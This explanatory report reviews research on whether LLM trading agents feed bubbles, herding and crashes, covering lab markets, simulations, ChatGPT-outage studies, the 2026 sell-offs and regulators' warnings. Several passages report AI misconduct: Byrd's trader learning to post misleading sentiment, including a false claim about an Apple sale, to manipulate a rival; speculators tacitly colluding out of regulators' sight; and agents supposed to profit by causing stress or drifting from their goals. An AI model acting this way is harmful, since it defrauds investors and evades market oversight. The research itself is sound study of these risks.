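Economists have studied bubbles in laboratory markets since the 1980s because they know the asset's fundamental value in those markets. Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) used one of these designs in *LLM Trading*, with 20 copies of a single model in each market. Every trader starts with four shares and 100 units of cash. In each period, a share pays 0.4 or 1.0 with equal probability, and cash earns 5 percent interest. After 30 periods, the experimenters buy back every share for 14. The average payment of 0.7 is 5 percent of 14, so a share is worth 14 throughout.

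Ouyang and Sui (2026), in *Dissecting AI Trading*, ran almost the same market with 14 models and 20 periods. Taking the square root of each study's mean squared error gives a typical pricing error:

| Traders | Study | Typical error on a share worth 14 |
|---|---|---|
| People (average price in 19 markets) | Henning and colleagues | 20.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | Henning and colleagues | 5.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Henning and colleagues | 0.7 |
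| Llama 3.1 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 10.7 |
| GPT-4o Mini | Ouyang and Sui | 10.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Ouyang and Sui | 0.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | Ouyang and Sui | 0.03 |

Henning and colleagues concluded that LLMs price shares much more rationally than people do. The table supports this for the models they tested, but Ouyang and Sui's results show that how rationally LLMs price shares depends heavily on the model. Two versions of Llama with the same number of parameters differed by a factor of about 50.

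Ouyang and Sui also traced each step of the loop. After the price rose 10 percent in one period, agents raised their forecast of the return over the next ten periods by about 6 percentage points. Their trades matched their forecasts more closely than human investors' trades usually do. When agents offered to buy more shares than others offered to sell, the price tended to rise in the next period, which seemed to confirm the forecast. During bubbles, agents' written plans often described buying an overpriced share to sell to someone else later.

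Prompts that encouraged agents to chase trends made bubbles larger, and prompts that directed them to fundamental value made bubbles smaller. In a simulated market with an order book, Lopez-Lira found that agents followed their assigned strategy even when it lost money, and that whether bubbles formed depended on the mix of strategies. So an investor who tells an agent to buy whatever is rising can't rely on it to stop when the price is far above fundamental value.

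Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, found the largest bubbles. Their market has six agents, who forecast the price for 50 periods and earn more when their forecasts are accurate. The forecasts also set the price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The share pays an average of 3 per period and the interest rate is 5 percent, so the share is worth 60. If every agent forecasts 60, the price is 60. Each extra unit in the average forecast adds about 0.95 to the price. Agents who expect the last price to continue will bring the price slowly back to 60, so a bubble can form only if agents expect a rise to lead to further rises.

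Saxena and colleagues defined a bubble as a price above 300 for at least three periods. Five of the six human groups in the original experiment produced one. Of 15 LLMs, each tested in its own markets, four produced a bubble in every run and a fifth did so in 40 percent of runs. Three kept the price at or very near 60, and the other seven made biased forecasts but produced no bubbles. Newer models did not always do better. OpenAI's o3 always produced a bubble, while the older GPT-4.1 never did.

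Saxena and colleagues found that mixing models made the outcome hard to predict. In a market with six different models, only two of which produced bubbles on their own, bubbles formed in about half of 50 runs, sometimes after a long calm. Henning and colleagues saw something similar on a smaller scale, with a bubble in one of three markets that mixed their six models. Investors who hope that a wider choice of models will prevent bubbles may therefore be disappointed, though Saxena and colleagues tested only one mixture, and another might be much steadier.

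The sensible models changed their behaviour when most of the market consisted of a bubble-prone model. Saxena and colleagues put one copy of Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5 Mini among five copies of Qwen3-14B, which always produced bubbles. Both began by forecasting 60, but switched to following the trend because those forecasts earned too little. Gemini began predicting the others' forecasts and earned 67 percent more than GPT-5 Mini. Bubbles formed slightly faster with Gemini in the market than with six copies of Qwen, and more slowly with GPT-5 Mini.

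Bubbles form more easily in this market than in a real one, because nobody can bet against them. An agent that knows the share is worth 60 can't sell it at 600, and honest forecasts of 60 only reduce its earnings. But the laboratory tests are also too easy in one respect, because agents receive all the numbers they need to calculate the fundamental value. A retail agent looking at Tarn can't be that certain of what the share is worth.

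### Agents that manage household savings

A feedback loop can also run through rules that protect investors from losses, as in Kohli's simulation of agents that hold 20 large US stocks and cash. The agents are simple programs, but Kohli set the correlation between their opinions to match measurements of real LLMs. The simulation draws its underlying stock returns from 1990 to 2022 in random blocks averaging 20 days.

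Each trading day goes as follows:

1. Some clients talk to their agents, more of them after a large market move, and those agents revise their opinions of the stocks.
2. Every agent checks risk. Half of them cut their holdings when the market becomes too volatile, and 30 percent halve their holdings after the client has lost 15 percent.
3. The agents trade the same day, and their orders move prices.
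4. The new prices change the volatility and losses that the agents will see at the next check.

Kohli measured the tail loss, the agent-caused five-day fall that the market exceeds only 1 percent of the time. It was 0.62 percent when agents held 1 percent of the market, 1.41 percent when they held 5 percent, and 2.16 percent when they held 15 percent. Doubling the agents' share raises the tail loss by a bit less than 40 percent. These figures are rough. Another set of runs, with what seem to be the same settings, gave a tail loss of 1.95 percent at a 5 percent share.

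Ordinary measures of risk would give little warning. Even with a 15 percent share, agents raised the market's annual volatility only from 19.5 to 19.7 percent.

Shared risk rules caused these market-wide falls, while shared opinions mainly affected single stocks. When Kohli let agents act more strongly on their opinions, large five-day moves in single stocks grew from 3.9 to 4.9 percent, but the tail loss for the whole market barely changed.

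The repeated loop seems to have contributed little, however. In the harshest version, every agent had risk rules and price impact stayed proportional to order size. The tail loss reached 10.5 percent when agents held 20 percent of the market, yet the estimated g was at most 0.06, which turns a 1 percent fall into a 1.06 percent fall. Most of the damage evidently came from agents reacting together to the same real fall rather than to one another's selling. The estimate of g may be too low, because it relates agents' trades to the previous day's return, while a rule triggered by a 15 percent loss can respond to weeks of falling prices.

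Kohli also replayed seven historical falls with agents holding 10 percent of the market:

| Episode | Deepest fall without agents | Change with agents |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 pandemic crash | 39.7% | 8.6 points deeper |
| 1998 hedge fund crisis | 25.3% | 2.5 points deeper |
| 2011 euro crisis | 18.8% | 1.8 points deeper |
| 2000–01 dot-com crash | 26.3% | 1.1 points deeper |
| 2018 volatility shocks | 23.2% | 0.9 points deeper |
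| 2022 bear market | 17.8% | About the same |
| 2008 financial crisis | 67.8% | 1.5 points shallower |

The speed of the crash explains much of the difference. In 2020, prices fell so fast that agents were still selling near the bottom. In 2008, agents sold early, pushing prices down by as much as 6 percent, and bought back before the market reached its low.

The result for 2020 may be too high. Kohli treats the historical returns as changes in fundamental value, but real funds with similar risk rules also sold that spring, so the historical prices already include some of the effect that the simulated agents add. Kohli also assumes that agents hold far more of the market than they do today.

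### When a falling price produces posts

Suppose Tarn's share price falls 2 percent because a pension fund sells shares to raise cash. A website publishes "Tarn shares slide", and Reddit users start to ask what is wrong with the company. An agent with no rule about prices reads all this as bad news and sells. The price falls again, and people write more posts.

Both halves of this loop occur on real social media. Cookson and colleagues found that posts became more negative and more numerous after sharp market falls, and that days of heavy posting tended to precede further falls. But the loop can be very weak. In Tetlock's study of a Wall Street Journal column, a 1 percent fall made the next column pessimistic enough to lower the following day's return by about 0.005 percent, so g was about 0.005. A loop through Reddit posts about one small company could be much stronger, especially if agents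 search for posts every few minutes, but nobody seems to have measured its g.

TwinMarket, the simulation by Yang and colleagues, comes closest to including the whole loop, since its investors' orders set the prices they later discuss on the forum. But we can't tell how much the loop added to the sharp fall after the false rumours, because the rumours alone were a reason to sell. A run in which investors couldn't see any posts written after the price began to fall would help separate the two effects.

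These investors may also represent real ones poorly. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions*, tested TwinMarket with prompts that described increasingly cautious investors. The average order from its value investors should have shrunk, but it rose from 0.91 to 3.65 percent of their wealth between the first prompt and the third. Increasing the number of investors from 50 to 500 didn't consistently make prices more realistic either. The tests used Qwen3-8B, a small model, so TwinMarket may behave better with GPT-4o, which its designers used.

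A designer could weaken the loop by removing articles and posts that only report a price move, or by making the agent look for a new fact about the company before it sells. These checks would catch "Tarn shares slide", but they would be less reliable with a post that says "something is badly wrong at Tarn", because the agent can't easily tell whether the writer knows something or is only reacting to the price.

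### When agents write the posts

Agents can also write posts that other agents read. Byrd (2025), in *Exploring Sentiment Manipulation by LLM-Enabled Intelligent Trading Agents*, built a simulated trader that learns to do this for profit. The trader chooses two numbers about every 30 seconds. One sets how many shares it tries to buy or sell, and the other sets how positive its next post should be. A small Llama model then writes the post, using the latest orders in the market. Byrd gave the trader only the goal of increasing its portfolio's value and did not tell it what either number did.

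About once a minute, a second trader reads a sample of posts, scores their tone and bets that the price will rise if the tone is positive or fall if it is negative. Both traders operate in a replay of real Nasdaq orders for eight stocks and one fund.

The posting trader earned an average of about $803 per session when it could post, about 50 percent more than the $533 it earned when it couldn't. Its profits rose in seven of the nine securities. Byrd concluded that it had learned to use posts to influence the other trader. Through trial and error, the program seems to have found a strategy similar to talking up a share in order to sell it, which is a form of fraud in the US.

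The 50 percent gain is weaker evidence than it appears. The trader that read the posts lost only about $2.45 more per session, so most of the extra $270 must have come from the replayed historical orders, which couldn't react to either trader. Results for a single stock also typically varied by nearly $2,000 from one trial to the next, so luck may explain part of the gain. And both traders were tested on data that the posting trader had learned from.

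The posts were often wrong. One said that someone had sold 10,000 Apple shares within minutes, when no such sale had happened. An agent that checked posts against the trading record would have rejected it. Byrd's reader never checked anything and never learned which posts had cost it money. A reader that tracked each account's accuracy could learn to ignore the posting trader, and the profit from posting would disappear.

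### Will other traders stop the loop?

Any loop that pushes a price away from fundamental value lets traders profit by taking the other side. Alsahli (2026), in *AI Herding, Retail Investors, and New Sources of Alpha*, suggests that professional fund managers could benefit from herding by retail investors who use AI. Their trades would also weaken the loop, even if they bought fewer shares than the retail investors sold. If each 1 percent fall in Tarn causes selling that would lower the price another 0.9 percent, but also attracts buying that offsets 0.4 points of that, g drops from 0.9 to 0.5 and the total fall shrinks from 10 percent to 2 percent.

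Kohli's simulation has no traders who specialise in betting against the agents, so its losses may be too large. But Kohli points out that such traders could also sell ahead of the agents, as some did with portfolio insurers in 1987.

In 1990, the economists Bradford De Long, Andrei Shleifer, Lawrence Summers and Robert Waldmann explained why well-informed traders might make a bubble worse. Suppose a speculator learns that good news tomorrow will raise Tarn's value from $50 to $52. If everyone else cared only about value, she would buy until the price reached $52. But she knows that some investors buy whatever went up the day before, so she buys until it reaches $53. The next day, these investors see the $3 rise and push the price to $55. She sells to them, and the price eventually falls back to $52. *Learning AI Agents, Market Makers, and Stress in Automated Markets* (2026) derives a similar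 result for AI agents that learn by trial and error.

In *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning* (2025), Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji tested whether several AI speculators could discover this strategy together. They simulated a market with informed speculators, investors who buy after prices rise, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to trade against mispricing. Like some of the investors in the mutual fund experiment, the speculators were Q-learning programs, but they could also plan by anticipating how a trade today would affect the market later.

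*AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) reports that after a real increase in a share's value, trading programs bought together and pushed the price above fundamental value. They then sold to the investors who had followed the rise, and the price fell back. Simpler programs that only react to past results did not show this pattern. Because the trading programs did not communicate, hiding agents' messages from one another would not prevent the pattern, and regulators looking for evidence of an agreement between traders would not find any.

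Goldstein argues that such experiments are quite credible guides to real markets because an algorithm, unlike a person, has no awareness of being in a laboratory. That removes one common objection, but the programs still learned their strategy in a market that the researchers designed, with a steady supply of investors who chase rising prices. In a real market, those investors might run out of money or change their rules.

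A trader that reacts to price moves it helped cause can still benefit other investors. In a theoretical model by Banerjee and Szydlowski (2025), a Q-learning trader buys more of a risky asset after good returns, which its own buying helped to cause. This makes prices more volatile, but other investors can be better off on average when they badly need someone to share their risk.

Arbitrageurs with enough money could help keep bubbles like those in Dou, Goldstein and Ji's market from growing large in practice. They could sell Tarn short as soon as it rose above $52, which would leave the speculators little to gain by pushing the price higher. But short selling is often expensive or impossible in small stocks that are popular on social media, so this protection is probably weakest for the shares that retail agents are most likely to move.

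## Has AI made real investors trade more alike?

Some evidence suggests that ChatGPT has made investors trade more alike, but the most direct test found no significant effect. Several studies also suggest that AI helps prices reflect news sooner. News reports linked the software-stock sell-off of February 2026 and the broader decline that autumn to worries about AI, but no public evidence shows that AI-assisted trading caused either.

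### How to measure herding

The usual measure comes from a 1992 study of 769 US pension funds by Josef Lakonishok, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny. For each stock and period, they compared the share of buyers with the share they would expect if investors had decided independently:

herding = |b − p| − a

- b is the share of buyers among the investors in the group who traded the stock
- p is the same share across all stocks
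- a is the average gap between b and p that chance alone would produce

Suppose ten Robinhood customers trade Tarn in one week and eight of them buy. Across all stocks, half of the customers' trades are purchases, so the gap is 0.80 − 0.50 = 0.30. Chance alone would produce an average gap of 0.12, as with the share of heads in ten coin tosses. Subtracting this gives a measure of 0.18. If 80 out of 100 customers buy, the gap is still 0.30, but the average gap from chance is only 0.04, so the measure is 0.26.

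A lopsided week of trading in one stock is weak evidence of herding, because ten investors who each tossed a coin to decide whether to buy or sell would split 8–2 or more unevenly about 11 percent of the time. Researchers therefore average over many stocks and periods. The pension funds' average was 0.027, roughly what we would see if 52.7 percent of the funds trading a stock were on the same side.

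The measure can miss a crash completely. If all the customers sell every stock they trade, b and p are both zero, and so is the measure.

The measure also can't distinguish investors copying each other from investors responding separately to the same information. It is 0.18 for Tarn whether the eight buyers followed a list of the most-bought stocks or their agents separately read the same good results. To tell these apart, researchers need to know what the customers saw, or find a time when one shared source of information suddenly disappeared.

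### What changed when ChatGPT went down

During a ChatGPT outage, all its users lose the same tool at once, usually for technical reasons unrelated to the stock market. In *When ChatGPT Stops Talking*, Xiaoxue He (2026) studied 21 full outages during US trading hours in 2023 and 2024, lasting from 16 minutes to a whole trading day. The study compared each five-minute interval for a stock with the same interval on the previous five trading days.

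Public trading records don't show who placed an order, so the study had to infer which trades came from individuals. Brokers often send individuals' orders to trading firms that fill them away from the exchanges, at prices a fraction of a cent better than the best public offer. The study counted trades at such prices as retail. The final sample had 2,340 stocks and about 1.56 million intervals.

| Measure | During outages |
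|---|---|
| Retail trading volume | 5.6% lower |
| Number of retail trades | 6.3% lower |
| One-sidedness of retail orders | No significant change |
| Price variation explained by the main common movement in an industry | 14.1%, compared with 20.8% normally |
| Price variation explained by the main common movement in the market | 11.4%, compared with 17.0% normally |
| Price impact | 15% lower |
| Volatility specific to single companies | 12.1% lower |
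| Volatility of the whole market | 27.5% lower |

He's paper concludes that ChatGPT makes individuals' beliefs more alike, leads them to overreact together, and makes markets less liquid and more volatile. The drop in volume is good evidence that some individuals used ChatGPT when they traded, but the evidence that it made them trade alike is weaker.

Of these results, one-sidedness is the closest to the Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny measure. If ChatGPT led individual investors to trade on the same side, their buy and sell orders should have been more balanced without it. They were slightly less balanced, but the difference could easily be due to chance.

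The study relies instead on indirect signs. For example, the balance between retail purchases and sales swung more from one interval to the next during outages, which could mean that ChatGPT normally coordinates people's trading. But a balance based on fewer trades is noisier. The average interval had 65 retail trades, and outages reduced that by about four. If people traded independently, that drop alone would raise the standard deviation of the balance by about 0.004 on the usual scale from −1 to 1. The study estimates a rise of 0.006, so if the study uses that scale, fewer trades could explain much of the result.

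The common price movements are also hard to interpret, because prices depend on everyone's trades, not just those of individual investors. In retail orders, the study found the expected pattern of common movements within industries but no significant effect for the whole market.

Individual investors normally lean slightly towards selling stocks that rose overnight and buying those that fell, which cushions price moves. The most worrying result is that this tendency was roughly five or six times as strong during ChatGPT outages. ChatGPT may therefore discourage some people from buying after a fall, which would fit the finding that LLMs expect recent trends to continue.

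The evidence of overreaction is mixed. When ChatGPT was working, prices fell for about 15 minutes after heavy retail selling and then recovered over three to five days, as they would if the selling had temporarily pushed them down. The recovery was weaker after selling during outages, but for selling as a whole the difference was of borderline statistical significance. By contrast, ChatGPT may have helped buyers. In results presented in June 2026, purchases during outages did significantly worse over the next three days than purchases at other times.

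The volatility figures are probably too large. It's hard to see how a 5.6 percent drop in retail volume could make the whole market 27.5 percent less volatile, even if some professionals lost ChatGPT too. With only 21 outages, a few unusual weeks can strongly affect the estimates. The outage on 20 March 2023 made up almost a tenth of the total outage time, and its comparison days came from the week after Silicon Valley Bank failed, when markets were exceptionally turbulent.

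### Better informed, or just more alike?

Other researchers found similar changes during outages but drew nearly the opposite conclusion. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025), in *Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?*, studied eight ChatGPT outages between February and August 2023 and included professional investors. Two articles from the researchers' own university report different falls in trading volume, roughly 10 percent in Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* and roughly 6 percent in Lee's *Accounting for AI in the stock market*. The decline began only about 30 minutes into an outage, so people were probably using ChatGPT to understand information rather than to place orders.

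Price impact and volatility fell in this study too, but Cheng, Lin and Zhao attribute the declines to a drop in informed trading. Market makers raise the price after a purchase because the buyer may know something, so a purchase moves the price less when fewer informed people trade. Lower price impact during an outage therefore fits both explanations, and later price movements are a better test.

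In a working-paper version, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024) used the drop in each company's trading volume during outages to estimate how much its investors relied on AI. They found early evidence that AI-assisted trading made prices more informative in the long run. This evidence is weaker than the drop in volume itself, because companies whose investors rely on AI may also differ in other ways. Cheng told Lee that the benefit came from a fairly small number of users, and that if nearly everyone relied on one tool, there would "only be one voice in the market".

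Both explanations could be partly right. Volume fell more among institutions than among individuals. Professionals may use ChatGPT to find information, while some individuals may overreact when they use it. *Generative AI and Asset Management* found that hedge funds using generative AI earned 2 to 4 percent more a year than other hedge funds, after adjusting for risk, and made prices more efficient. Other kinds of funds didn't benefit from using it.

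The best evidence that individual investors trade on a shared interpretation comes from earnings calls, in which executives discuss a company's results. Anne Chang, Xi Dong, Xiumin Martin and Changyun Zhou used ChatGPT to score the tone of 19 years of these calls. Koziatek (2025) reports in *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* that individuals' trades began to align with the scores almost immediately after ChatGPT's release. The alignment nearly disappeared during ChatGPT outages, which makes a coincidence less likely.

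This looks like a correlated response, but it may have made individuals better investors. The scores helped predict returns, and short sellers had been trading in line with them for years. Orders can also follow ChatGPT more closely without becoming more one-sided if people previously relied just as heavily on another signal, such as the recent price trend. The drawback is that individuals who might once have bought what short sellers were selling may now be selling too.

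Individual investors may also take opposite sides of a trade because their models disagree. Cheng and colleagues gave the same headlines to six models and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in disagreement between providers was associated with 4.6 percent more trading the next day. Individuals both bought and sold more, and the balance between the two hardly changed. Ambiguous news also divides people who don't use AI, so the models may not have caused the extra trading. But disagreement between the models predicted returns much less well during ChatGPT outages, which suggests that AI played some part.

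A chatbot's answers may also just reflect what investors already think. CUHK Business School describes a study of people's queries to a chatbot platform, which found that the answers tended to match existing market sentiment. A match between chatbots' answers and the day's price moves therefore isn't enough to show that the chatbots moved prices. But chatbots can still strengthen existing sentiment if people trust the answers and act on them.

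### The launch and the Italian ban

*Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and Synchronized Trading* (J. Wang, 2026), which Zhang cites, did find more one-sided trading. After ChatGPT's public launch, orders became more one-sided for companies whose reports are hard to follow, perhaps because investors who relied on the same models made the same mistakes. This is plausible, since people have more reason to ask a chatbot about such companies. The study by He points in the same direction, with weaker effects for companies that had more recent news.

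Comparing the months before and after a launch is riskier than comparing an outage with the previous few days, because much else changed over those months. For example, interest rates rose and a boom in AI stocks began. These changes could have affected hard-to-read companies differently from others.

The effect of AI may also change as more people use it. *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* presents a model in which AI first makes orders more informative, but correlated mistakes eventually outweigh this benefit. In the data, prices absorbed news more slowly during outages. Companies more exposed to ChatGPT also had larger gains in efficiency after its launch, and these gains peaked about 10.5 months later, in October 2023. The peak fits the theory, although a single peak could have other causes.

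A longer test came in April 2023, when Italy's privacy regulator blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks. *The impact of generative AI on information processing*, by Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, found that Italian analysts used less AI and issued fewer earnings forecasts than foreign analysts of the same companies. An earlier version of the study, *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that the gap between buying and selling prices widened, especially for companies that few analysts covered.

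That gap narrowed during the US outages, perhaps because they were much shorter than the ban. During a two-hour outage, market makers may face fewer well-informed traders, while analysts' existing forecasts remain available. During a month-long ban, investors also miss the forecasts that analysts would have written.

He mentions another study of the ban, by Even-Tov and colleagues, which found that investors' holdings became more correlated and their portfolios more volatile without ChatGPT. Chatbots may therefore help people diversify, but a person can hold a better mix of stocks and still trade them at the same time as everyone else.

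### The sell-offs of 2026

In February 2026, software companies lost some $2 trillion in value because investors feared competition from Claude. Investors who had never used a chatbot could have sold for the same reason. The fall also came about three months before Robinhood let customers' AI agents trade. Some sellers had probably asked a chatbot for advice, but prices and trading volumes can't show how many, or whether they would have sold anyway.

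The autumn decline was broader. The S&P 500 peaked on 6 October and was more than 10 percent lower by 20 November, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026). On 20 November alone, it lost 3.7 percent and the Nasdaq composite lost 5.3 percent. Nvidia's shares fell 47 percent between 7 October and 20 November, by Zhang's figures.

Investors had several reasons to sell. The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026) attributed an October drop to the cost of AI infrastructure. On 5 November, two days after the US midterm elections, the S&P 500 fell 4.4 percent. One worry, according to Kawa's *I told you so* (2026), was that limits on building data centres would hurt chip sales. Reports of an inquiry into Nvidia's accounting followed later that month.

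The Stochastic Parrot's *The same 3.7% AI selloff, and the causes the desks gave* (2026), an automated comparison of news coverage, found four explanations for the fall on 20 November: AI companies' high valuations, the midterms, interest rates and Nvidia's troubles. AI-assisted trading wasn't among them.

In *When the Robots All Sell*, Rickards (2026) warned on 21 October that AI systems trained on similar data could herd and start a panic. The warning was published before the worst days, so it can't be evidence of who sold on them.

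Robinhood customers had their second-largest day of net buying ever on Thursday 19 November, then their largest day of net selling of single stocks in 2026 on the Friday, according to *Retail capitulates with biggest day of selling in 2026* (Kawa, 2026), published by the Robinhood-owned outlet Sherwood News. The reversal could be herding, a correlated response to bad news, or feedback trading after a week in which the S&P 500 fell 8.6 percent. Kawa leans towards feedback trading and suggests that investors gave up waiting for good news and began to act on prices.

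These totals combine customers who use agents with the far larger number who don't. In late October, agentic accounts held about one dollar in every 1,600 on the platform, so they can't explain much of the swing in dollar terms. Many other customers may have asked a chatbot what to do, but the totals don't show what advice they got.

Other details suggest that investors didn't all sell together. Robinhood customers kept buying Nvidia, at more than twice the pace of any earlier period. On 5 November, individuals bought more than $100 million of stocks in the last ten minutes of trading, which offset much of their earlier selling, according to International Business Times' *Retail Investors Dumped Stocks As Wall Street Crashed* (2026). The three models in Zhang's record nearly always agreed on "Buy", even after the market had fallen, so investors who followed their joint calls would have been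 buying too.

### Which orders came from agents?

To show that AI contributed to a sell-off, researchers would need to compare investors who used it with similar investors who didn't. The public record of US stock trades shows the price, size and time of each trade but not who made it. Regulators can use audit trails to find out who placed an order, but Ren and colleagues point out that these trails show what an agent ordered, not why. Knowing which model an investor used may not be enough either, because the vendor can update it without the investor noticing. If someone asks ChatGPT about Tarn and then types in the order, the trading record contains no sign of AI.

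Robinhood could answer part of the question, because its customers' agents trade in separate accounts. It could calculate the Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny measure for those accounts and for the same customers' ordinary accounts, then compare agents that share a model with agents that don't. If rules required brokers to label agents' orders, outside researchers could make the same comparison. Even then, it could be hard to tell why the agents traded alike. None of the studies that Ren and colleagues reviewed recorded everything needed to reconstruct a single decision, and it is still unclear how a supervisor could examine many agents at once.

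Outages could also help to identify agents, since an agent that depends on Claude should stop trading during a Claude outage. *AIDA* (2026), a registry of AI outages, tested this on cryptocurrency bots, whose trades are public. Some of these bots profit from price differences between markets. Others make "sandwich" attacks, buying just before someone else's purchase and selling just after it. Both kinds kept trading within a few percent of their usual rates when AI providers went down, and the results rule out a drop of more than about a tenth. Most of these bots therefore seem either not to need a hosted model for each trade or to be able to switch quickly to another. The same test on Robinhood's agentic accounts would probably show a much larger drop, because those agents need a model to make decisions.

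## What have financial authorities concluded?

Central banks and regulators broadly agree that AI agents could deepen a market crisis by trading in similar ways, but few seem to think agents have enough control over money to do so yet. These authorities reason mainly from economic theory and earlier crises, because they have little data on how trading agents behave.

Authorities usually call this danger "herding", but they mostly describe correlated responses. The low rate of herding in the Federal Reserve staff experiments therefore addresses only part of their concern.

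### The argument about uniformity

In *Deep Learning and Financial Stability* (2020), Gary Gensler and Lily Bailey of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected deep learning, which trains large neural networks to find patterns in data, to make finance more efficient and accessible to more people. But they argued that if most firms adopted it, many might train their models on the same data and hire specialists who had learned the same methods, so one flaw could affect them all. They described possible paths to a crisis but did not estimate how likely any of them was.

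Gensler went much further in October 2023, when as SEC chair he told the Financial Times that an AI-driven financial crisis within about a decade was "nearly unavoidable" unless regulators acted.

In November 2024 the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates regulators from the largest economies, listed correlated trading as one of four main dangers of AI in finance. The others were dependence on a few suppliers, cyberattacks, and poor models or data. In an article that year, the European Central Bank (ECB) connected correlated trading with dependence on a few suppliers. It warned that if many institutions used a few AI providers to choose investments, demand for some assets could become distorted and the later correction could be costly, according to Finance Magnates' *ECB Sounds the Alarm on AI in Finance*.

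Dependence on a few suppliers can also do harm if one of them stops working. The foreword to the ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026), published in November, lists reliance on a small group of providers as an operational risk of this kind. A backup provider would help during an outage, but it wouldn't help much against a shared mistake if its model made the same one.

The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms' conduct in the UK, surveyed UK financial firms in 2024. The three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44 percent of all the suppliers that firms named, up from 18 percent in 2022. This is good evidence of growing dependence on a few suppliers, but weak evidence about how firms trade, because two firms can buy the same model and use it for different jobs.

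The International Monetary Fund (IMF) reported in its *Global Financial Stability Report* of October 2024 that exchange-traded funds that used AI to choose investments replaced their holdings about once a month, while other actively managed share funds did so less than once a year. The IMF also looked at US share prices after the Federal Reserve published its meeting minutes, and found that their direction in the first 15 seconds had become a better guide to where they would be after 15 minutes. It concluded that AI could make markets more efficient and improve risk management, but could also make prices more volatile in a crisis.

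Neither finding shows that AI-driven investors trade alike. A fund can trade every day and still make different trades from every other fund. The IMF also dated the start of the change in share prices to 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released, when very few traders could have been using an LLM.

In December 2025, scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for threats to the EU's financial system, published *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk*. They were concerned about similar models, speed, concentration among providers and excessive trust in AI. They matched these features of AI with known causes of financial crises, such as heavy borrowing. This is a sensible way to decide what to monitor, but it can't show how large the effects would be.

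### Why agents might all sell at once

Jón Danielsson of the London School of Economics and Andreas Uthemann of the Bank of Canada made a more detailed theoretical case in *Artificial Intelligence and Financial Crises* (2024). They start by observing that financial firms care about profit nearly all the time, but mostly about survival in a severe crisis. When bad news arrives, each firm must decide whether to run, by selling and collecting its cash, or to stay.

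Suppose two funds each own 10,000 Tarn shares and, as in the first Tarn example, buyers are offering to take 1,000 shares at each ten-cent step down from $50.00. The fund that sells first gets an average of $49.55 a share and the other gets an average of $48.55, so being slower costs the second fund $10,000.

If a share is still worth $50 and both funds can wait, neither should sell. But if each might have to sell later, perhaps because a lender demands it, each has a reason to sell first, even without seeing the other sell, as in the mutual fund experiment.

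AI agents could work out much faster than people whether to pull money out. Danielsson and Uthemann think the agents will tend to absorb small shocks by buying assets that have become cheap, but may all decide to sell in a large shock. A crisis that once took days could then take minutes or hours, leaving central banks much less time to lend to firms that need cash.

If this theory is right, years of calm trading by agents would not be very reassuring, because it predicts calm until a large shock comes. Similarly, the agents in Kohli's simulation barely changed the market's annual volatility but made some of its worst falls deeper. Predicting calm until a large shock also makes the theory hard to test. Danielsson and Uthemann say that AI could make the system either more or less stable, depending on the size of the shock and the goals that firms give their AI, and they have no data from a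 crisis in which agents took part.

Agents might also learn to profit from instability. *Monsters in the deep?* (Hall, 2024) examines how AI could threaten financial stability. Jonathan Hall is an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee (FPC), which watches for threats to the UK's financial system. He was concerned with "deep trading agents", which are trading programs based on neural networks. According to FIN.'s *BoE looks at AI and financial stability*, he thought these agents could make markets brittle and highly correlated, and that their incentives could conflict with the public good.

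In its April 2025 report, *Artificial intelligence in the financial system*, the FPC gave the example of a model that might learn that it makes more money when markets are under stress, then act to make stress more likely. Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described a similar possibility in February 2025, that agents told to maximise profit might all arrive at strategies that amount to coordinated manipulation, and so feed bubbles and crashes.

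Hall returned to the subject in November 2026, warning that autonomous trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The warning about collusion has some experimental support, because the trading programs Goldstein described learned to push up a price together without communicating. But those programs learned from the results of a great many trades. A retail agent that reads Reddit and places an occasional order gets far less feedback, so it is less likely to discover such a strategy by accident.

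Agents can also coordinate in ways that hurt themselves. *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an ECB research bulletin on the mutual fund experiment, points out that colluding programs all gain, whereas the experiment's Q-learning programs trapped one another in a run that left them all worse off. A regulator who looked only for agents making unusually large profits would miss this kind of coordination.

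### How soon could it happen?

The Bank of England has become more worried about agents since 2025, although its view of how widely firms use them has changed little. In October 2025, Hall told Parliament's Treasury Committee that the Bank saw no current systemic risk from AI in financial markets, but that herding was a potential risk (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*).

The committee later accused the Bank of taking a "wait-and-see" approach. In an April 2026 letter, the Bank of England replied that firms had not yet adopted generative or agentic AI in a way that would pose systemic risk. It also rejected the criticism and said it was already running scenarios and simulations, with tests that would focus on herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026).

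The Bank's tone changed in June, when Sarah Breeden, its deputy governor for financial stability, told a central banking conference that rules for finance "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents". In *Agents of change* (Breeden, 2026), she warned that agents that respond alike to the same prompts or triggers could make prices more volatile in a crisis, especially if their goals drifted from the ones they were given. She also thought it unrealistic to expect a person to check everything agents do.

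Reuters described Breeden's speech as a sign that AI needed its own regulation, after years in which the Bank of England had called existing rules sufficient (Seers, in *Bank of England's Breeden signals new rules to govern agentic AI*). Breeden herself said only that more sophisticated governance "may be needed", and her most immediate concern was cyberattacks, not trading. She also expected AI to bring benefits, including economic growth and better tools for central banks to spot trouble.

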